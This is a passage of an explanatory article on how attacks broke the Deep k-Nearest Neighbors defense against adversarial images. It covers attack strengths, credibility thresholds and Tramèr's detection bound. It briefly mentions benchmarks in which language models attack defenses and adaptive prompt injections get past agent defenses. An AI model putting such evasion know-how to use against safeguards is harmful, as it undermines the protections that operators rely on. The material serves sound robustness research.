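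These figures may also explain why CW did so badly against DkNN in 2018. CW stops soon after the plain network makes a mistake, at an average perturbation norm of about 1.4. If fooling DkNN typically takes a norm of 1.75, most of CW's perturbations are too small.

Each number in the table is an upper limit on the smallest change that would fool the classifier, since a better attack might find a smaller one. Sitawarin and Wagner could compare their attacks with the true minimum in one simple case, plain kNN with k = 1, deciding between 3s and 5s with 1,000 training images of each. The true minimum, found by the exact method of Yang and colleagues, averaged 2.48. The minimum-norm attack averaged 2.75, 11% higher, and the 2019 attack averaged 3.43, 39% higher. The exact method took 30 hours, compared with five minutes for the minimum-norm attack.

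No such check exists for DkNN, so its true figure may be well below 1.75. The 1.40 that CW found for the plain network is probably more accurate, because CW uses the network's own gradients and doesn't have to approximate a vote. If so, the table overstates DkNN's advantage over the plain network. This bias can't explain why adversarial training scored higher than the kNN designs, because a better attack on those designs could only lower their scores further.

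Testing with a weak attack can also rank defenses in the wrong order. The Dubey design looked slightly more robust than DkNN under the 2019 attack, but the 2020 attack could fool it with a smaller change to the image than an undefended network required. Dubey and colleagues had built their defense for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and Sitawarin and Wagner did not conclude from a small MNIST version that the original would fail.

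### The attackers' own defense

Sitawarin and Wagner had made this kind of mistake themselves. In June 2019, three months after their first attack on DkNN, they proposed the single-layer design as a defense in *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*. They reported that fooling their best MNIST model took a mean ℓ2 change of 3.07, against 2.3 for the best earlier defense in their comparison. Their model searched for neighbors in the representations of an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input. On CIFAR-10, the mean change was 2.30 for an adversarially trained network with kNN and 1.24 for the same network without it.

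Sitawarin and Wagner measured the kNN models mainly with a version of their own 2019 attack and the plain networks with CW. Their attack was weaker and found larger changes, which gave the kNN models an advantage. They acknowledged that it had probably missed the smallest changes, and they tried to check its results with the boundary attack, which is slow and uses only the classifier's labels, not gradients. On the first 100 test images, the two attacks gave similar results for most of the models they compared. For one adversarially trained model, the boundary attack found changes of about 2.0, much smaller than those from the gradient attack. They attributed this to misleading gradients in that model and kept their conclusions about the others.

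The minimum-norm attack overturned those conclusions. Adding kNN to an adversarially trained MNIST network had raised the change an attack needed from 2.91 to 3.04 in the June 2019 tests, but adding single-layer kNN to such a network lowered it from 2.83 to 2.30 in the 2020 tests. The tests were not identical, since the later model used k = 5 instead of 75. Sitawarin and Wagner marked their defense's code as deprecated and called its published empirical results inaccurate. They now saw no significant improvement over adversarial training, except possibly in clean accuracy.

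In their June 2019 work, Sitawarin and Wagner also proved a lower bound, valid for any attack, on the change an attacker would need against a specially built network with k = 1. When the search used the network's first layer, 80% of MNIST test images were provably safe from any ℓ2 change below 0.5, and 36% from any change below 1. The bound averaged 0.86 and their attack needed 1.82 on average, so the average smallest change that would succeed lies between the two. A better attack can lower only the upper figure. The proof does not carry over to DkNN's vote among 75 neighbors at several layers, and DkNN has no comparable guarantee.

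### Tests on color images

Defenses that work on MNIST, an easy dataset, often fail on harder ones. Wang and colleagues tested DkNN on CIFAR-10, using k = 5 and an adversarially trained network. The attacks could change each color value by up to 8 levels out of 255. The table shows accuracy under each attack for each set of convolutional layer blocks that DkNN searched. The last column shows accuracy under their own attack after they retrained the network with their defense, also called ASK.

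| Layers searched | Gradient attack (2019) | Li and colleagues' attack | ASK attack | ASK attack on ASK defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block 3 | 60.7% | 58.9% | 35.1% | 42.7% |
| Block 4 | 50.8% | 50.5% | 36.7% | 43.6% |
| Blocks 3 and 4 | 54.85% | 54.1% | 41.0% | 45.9% |

Tests with the 2019 attack overestimated robustness here by 14 to 26 percentage points, although that attack had seemed very effective on MNIST. Keeping the choice of layers secret would not have helped the defender much. When Wang and colleagues aimed the ASK attack at both blocks 3 and 4, accuracy still fell to 38.6% with DkNN searching only block 3 and to 37.1% with it searching only block 4.

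Adversarial training accounts for most of the 41.0% accuracy that remained. Without the neighbor search, the network kept 31.65% accuracy at the same budget against projected gradient descent, an attack closely related to BIM. If the two attacks are about equally strong, the neighbor search added between 3 and 9 points. This is more encouraging than the MNIST result, where adding DkNN to an adversarially trained network let an attacker succeed with a smaller change to the image.

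The ASK defense extends adversarial training. Besides examples that fool the network's output, it trains on examples that pull the hidden representations toward other classes, using nearly the same formula as the ASK attack. This raised accuracy under that attack by 5 to 8 points on CIFAR-10 and by 1 to 4 points on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten ImageNet classes. The defense also improved the results against the two older attacks. But its designers also wrote the strongest attack in the evaluation and trained the network to resist that kind of attack, so an attack with a different objective would be a harder test.

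### Other broken defenses

DkNN's history is common among defenses against adversarial examples. Carlini and colleagues count more than thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis showed to be ineffective. Researchers often broke several at once, including ten in a 2017 paper, thirteen in a 2020 paper by Tramèr and colleagues, and nine in a 2022 paper. According to Carlini and colleagues, the most common reason for a mistaken claim of robustness is that a defense hides or distorts the gradients that attacks rely on. A neighbor vote inherently does this, even when that isn't the intent.

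No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses, which is why Tramèr and colleagues wanted experts to tune each attack by hand. AutoAdvExBench tests whether language models can do this instead, using 51 implementations of defenses from 46 papers. The papers include Sitawarin and Wagner's withdrawn kNN defense but not DkNN, and the published results have no entry under the kNN defense's name. In early 2025 the best model on this set, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, cut accuracy to less than half its normal level for 11 of the 51. It produced a version with usable gradients for only 22, so it often failed to solve the problem that had also protected DkNN. Far more capable models have appeared since then, so these scores are now a historical baseline.

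The pattern extends beyond images. *AutoDojo* (2026) covers ten defenses against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads. Five of them almost completely stopped a fixed set of attacks on an agent running GPT-4o-mini, but adaptive attacks got through four of those five.

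## Can the credibility score detect the attacks?

A wrong label does less harm if its credibility is low enough for the defender to reject the image. In Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 tests on MNIST, clean images had a mean credibility of 0.66, compared with 0.10 for the images that fooled DkNN under the gradient attack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2. About 55% of the clean images scored above 0.9, and most of the attacked ones scored below 0.1.

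Rejecting images by a credibility threshold worked less well than the averages suggest. When Sitawarin and Wagner rejected every image with credibility below 0.1, 28% of the adversarial examples still passed at a budget of 0.2, and 43% passed at 0.3. Accuracy on clean images, counting a rejection as an error, fell from 98.83% to 91.15%, which is lower than the 95.74% that plain kNN achieves on raw pixels.

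The threshold removed many errors. At a budget of 0.3, where the attack fooled DkNN on every image, it cut the share of attacked images accepted with a wrong label from 100% to 43%. At 0.2, it cut that share from about 83% to about 23%, assuming that the 28% acceptance rate covers only images that had fooled DkNN. Sitawarin and Wagner considered credibility a more robust warning than softmax confidence. However, they designed their attack to find small changes and did not try to raise credibility, so an attacker who did try could expect to get more images past the threshold.

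### Why a threshold rejects clean images

Because credibility is the highest p-value of any label, DkNN rejects a clean image only if the correct label's p-value is below the threshold. Conformal prediction limits how often that happens.

If a new clean image and the 750 calibration images are all drawn at random from the same source, the chance that the new image's p-value for its correct label is below 0.1 is at most 75/751, or just under 10%. The p-value is below 0.1 only if fewer than 75 calibration images have a nonconformity score, computed with their correct labels, at least as high as the new image's. When all 751 images are ranked by this score, at most 75 can be that near the top, and the new image is as likely as any other to be one of them.

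A credibility threshold of t generally rejects at most about a fraction t of clean images. A better network doesn't change this, because it lowers the nonconformity of both calibration and new images. Ties reduce the fraction rejected, because DkNN counts calibration images with equal nonconformity toward the new image's credibility. For example, an image whose 300 neighbors all have the same label has a nonconformity of 0 and so a credibility of 1, no matter how many calibration images also have a nonconformity of 0.

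The loss of 7.7 percentage points at a threshold of 0.1 fits this limit. Sitawarin and Wagner expected a threshold to be even less attractive for house numbers and traffic signs, where Papernot and McDaniel had found more clean images with low credibility. But if the calibration images are representative, the share of clean images rejected at 0.1 should stay near or below 10% in these datasets too.

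Conformal prediction gives no such limit on missed attacks. The ranking argument concerns the p-value of the correct label, whereas an attacker succeeds by raising the p-value of a wrong one. The argument also assumes that the new image's rank is random, but a white-box attacker can keep changing an image until its credibility passes the threshold.

### Attacks with more room, or with credibility as the goal

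An attack that looks for the smallest successful change will usually produce low credibility. It can stop once 151 of the 300 neighbors support the wrong class, which leaves 149 that disagree, far more than for a typical digit. In Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 results, credibility rose when the attack was allowed to make larger changes.

| Attack on DkNN | Mean ℓ2 change | Mean credibility |
|---|---|---|
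| Gradient, ℓ2 penalty, no fixed limit | 2.164 | 0.05 |
| Gradient, ℓ∞ of 0.2 | 3.476 | 0.10 |
| Guide-image, ℓ2 of about 3.476 | 3.435 | 0.14 |
| Gradient, ℓ2 of about 3.476 | 3.375 | 0.38 |

The two gradient attacks that limited the size of the change altered images by almost the same ℓ2 distance, but credibility was nearly four times as high when the attack could concentrate the change on some of the pixels. Sitawarin and Wagner thought that more guide points, more steps and a smaller distance threshold η might raise credibility further. With a smaller η, the attack would keep pulling the image toward guide points that were already among its nearest neighbors, making them more likely to crowd out neighbors of other classes.

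Li and colleagues reported a mean credibility of 0.46 with a mean ℓ2 change of 3.005. They compared this credibility with the 0.10 that the 2019 attack reached under its ℓ∞ limit. The 0.38 in the last row is a closer comparison in ℓ2 terms, and against it their improvement is smaller. They also tried a threshold of 0.5, which rejected 71.42% of their adversarial examples and 47.54% of clean images. The second figure is close to the 50% limit from the ranking argument. The attack's strength in this test is unclear because its reported mean ℓ2 change of 0.3 is probably a misprint. It is far below what any other attack on DkNN needed.

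In 2020, Sitawarin and Wagner changed the stopping condition of their minimum-norm attack to produce images with high credibility. The attack saved an altered image only if enough of its neighbors belonged to the wrong class. The table gives the average size of the change needed. The last column shows how many pixels an attacker would have to turn from black to white to make a change of the same ℓ2 length.

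| What the attack had to achieve | Mean ℓ2 change | Equivalent in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Any wrong label | 1.75 | 3 |
| Wrong label, credibility of at least 0.275 | 3.39 | 11 or 12 |
| Wrong label, credibility of 1 | 4.03 | 16 |

A credibility of 0.275 already required about 98% of the neighbors to agree, because the neighbors of genuine digits so rarely disagree. Sitawarin and Wagner found that changes of this size were clearly visible and contained features of the wrong digit. They concluded that credibility is "potentially a good metric" for filtering out ℓ2 adversarial examples on MNIST, but warned that a better attack or a better choice of guide points might overturn this conclusion.

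This conclusion is more favorable to DkNN than the one from 2019, but the measurements largely agree. In both years, changes of about 3.4 produced moderate credibility. The 2019 figure of 0.38 is an average, which a few very high scores could pull up, whereas in 2020 every image had to reach 0.275. The 2020 test therefore shows more clearly how large a change an attacker needs to pass a given threshold. It still gives only an upper limit on that change, because Sitawarin and Wagner changed when the attack stopped, not the function it minimized.

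The visibility of a change depends on more than its ℓ2 length. The ℓ∞ adversarial examples of 2019 had a mean ℓ2 change of 3.476, slightly more than the visible changes of 2020, yet most of them still looked like the original digit. More than a quarter of the 2019 examples passed the 0.1 credibility threshold, although the attack did not aim for high credibility. The favorable conclusion of 2020 covers only ℓ2 attacks, and its tests did not include an ℓ∞ attack that aimed for high credibility. Li and colleagues' attack, a version of BIM, comes closest to one.

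Forcing an attacker to make a change of 3.39 requires a threshold of about 0.275, which can reject up to 27.5% of clean images. A threshold of 0.1 would reject fewer clean images, but the change needed would be somewhere between 1.75 and 3.39. The adversarially trained network in the same tests required a change of 2.83, kept 96.47% accuracy on clean images and did not reject any.

### The reply from DkNN's side

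Papernot and Frosst responded to Sitawarin and Wagner's 2019 attack in May of that year. They argued that accuracy under attack was "not sufficient to draw conclusions on the robustness of the DkNN", because an attacker also has to reach high credibility. They noted that most of the attack's adversarial examples had low credibility, and suggested this might be because it always aimed for the wrong class closest to the image. Targeting that class makes DkNN easier to fool but leaves the image ambiguous, as when the attack closed the loops of a 3 to make an 8.

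The reply was right that accuracy alone can't show whether DkNN works, since the main claim for it was about detection. But low credibility under an attack that wasn't designed to raise it is weak evidence for the defense. The reply also did not discuss the results with the 0.1 threshold.

A successful attack on credibility, as Papernot and Frosst themselves defined it, should leave the defender without a threshold that is high enough to detect abnormal inputs and low enough to accept most legitimate ones. By this criterion the 2019 attack partly succeeded, since 43% of adversarial examples passed at the larger budget even though the threshold had lowered clean accuracy by nearly 8 points. In the slides of their 2019 talk, Sitawarin and Wagner described credibility as "promising but not very effective currently".

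### Training a network for better detection

The original DkNN used networks trained in the ordinary way. Adversarial training was one way to improve them, but Papernot and Frosst decided against it because it makes the defender react to known attacks. In *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019) instead changed how the network arranges its representations.

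The soft nearest neighbor loss measures how mixed the classes are within a batch of b training examples:

loss = −(1/b) Σ_i log( Σ_{j ≠ i, same class} e^(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/T) / Σ_{j ≠ i} e^(−‖x_i − x_j‖²/T) )

Here x_i is an example's representation at one layer, and the temperature T sets how quickly a neighbor's weight falls with distance. The fraction is the share of the weight that belongs to neighbors of the example's own class. If T is 1 and an example has two neighbors, one of its own class at a squared distance of 1 and one of another class at a squared distance of 2, its own class has 73% of the weight and the loss is 0.31. If the two neighbors swap distances, the share drops to 27% and the loss rises to 1.31.

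Frosst and colleagues trained the network to classify correctly at the output while mixing examples of different classes in the hidden layers. They did this by making the loss, which is low when classes are well separated, as high as possible in those layers, although one might expect a neighbor-based defense to benefit from separation. They argue that the hidden layers then group images by features that several classes share. An abnormal input has few of these features, so it lands away from the normal data, where fewer of its neighbors belong to the predicted class.

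Frosst and colleagues tested the idea on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and SVHN, using FGSM and BIM attacks at many strengths. DkNN's average credibility tracked its accuracy more closely in the mixed networks than in ordinary ones. Clean accuracy also rose slightly, for example from an average of 98.82% to 99.16% on MNIST. They explicitly did not claim robustness to adversarial examples.

Their comparison uses averages, so it doesn't show how many attacks a threshold would catch. They also consider credibility ideal when correct predictions score 100% and wrong ones 0%, but a conformal p-value generally can't meet that standard. It ranks clean images against one another, so some correctly labeled images must score low unless nearly all of them tie.

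Frosst and colleagues' closest test to an adaptive attack assumed an attacker who knew about the new loss. The attacker trained another network with it, made adversarial examples for that network and tried them on the target. This was an easy test to pass, because they had found that adversarial examples transfer poorly between mixed networks. Their white-box attacks used the target network's own gradients but ignored the neighbor search and did not try to raise credibility. An attacker could account for the neighbor search and try to raise credibility, and the loss would help because it is already a smooth version of a neighbor vote. The ASK attack, which later lowered DkNN's accuracy on CIFAR-10, uses a similar formula.

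### Is detection easier than classification?

DkNN's main claim assumes that a defender who can't classify adversarial examples correctly may still be able to detect them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that one can turn a detector that is robust to changes of size ε into a classifier that is equally robust to changes of size ε/2, although running the classifier would take an impractical amount of computation.

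The proof is short. Suppose that a detector accepts an original image x and labels it correctly, and that it either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within a distance ε. An attacker submits an altered image x′ within ε/2 of x. The new classifier works as follows:

1. If the detector accepts x′, the classifier uses the detector's label.
2. If the detector rejects x′, the classifier searches all images within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label.

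The search always finds an image, because x is within range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 from x′ and therefore at most ε from x, so the detector labels it correctly. The idea comes from error-correcting codes, which can correct half as many errors as they can detect. Tramèr also proved the reverse, that a classifier robust at ε/2 gives an equally impractical detector robust at ε.

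The search in the second step makes the classifier impractical, so the link would matter little if unlimited computation made robust classification easy. Tramèr doubts that it would, because current classifiers seem to lack data more than computation. For instance, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 already reaches 100% accuracy on attacked training images but does much worse on new ones.

The result can be used to check published claims. Tramèr applied it to 14 detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best known. One detector for CIFAR-10 had a claimed robust accuracy of 75% at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at a budget of 1.45, but the best actual classifier reached only 30% at that budget. Most of the 14 evaluations had used no adaptive attacks, and other researchers had already broken several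 of the detectors.

DkNN was not among the 14 detectors, but the 2019 results allow the same calculation. Tramèr's estimate subtracts clean errors, false alarms and missed attacks from 100%. With a threshold of 0.1 and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.2, DkNN correctly accepted 91.15% of clean images and missed 28% of attacks, so the implied classifier would have about 63% accuracy at half that budget, 0.1. An adversarially trained MNIST classifier in Tramèr's comparison had 94% accuracy at 0.25, so DkNN's measured performance is believable but unimpressive. By the reverse result, that classifier would give a detector with 94% robust accuracy at 0.5, given unlimited computation.

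The ℓ2 results lead to a similar conclusion. Reaching a credibility of 0.275 takes a perturbation of 3.39. Half of that is about 1.7, almost the same as the 1.75 that fools DkNN without a threshold. The threshold therefore adds roughly the protection one would expect from allowing any classifier to reject inputs.

Papernot and McDaniel made a much stronger claim, that an attacker can reach high credibility only by changing what the image shows. They did not report false alarms and missed attacks at a fixed threshold, so Tramèr's calculation can't be applied to their results. But if the claim held for color images with few false alarms, it would imply that a network with no adversarial training can be turned into a classifier that resists any change up to half the size needed to alter what the image shows. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Tramèr's comparison did have adversarial training, and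 it kept 79% accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 4 levels out of 255 and only 44% at 13.
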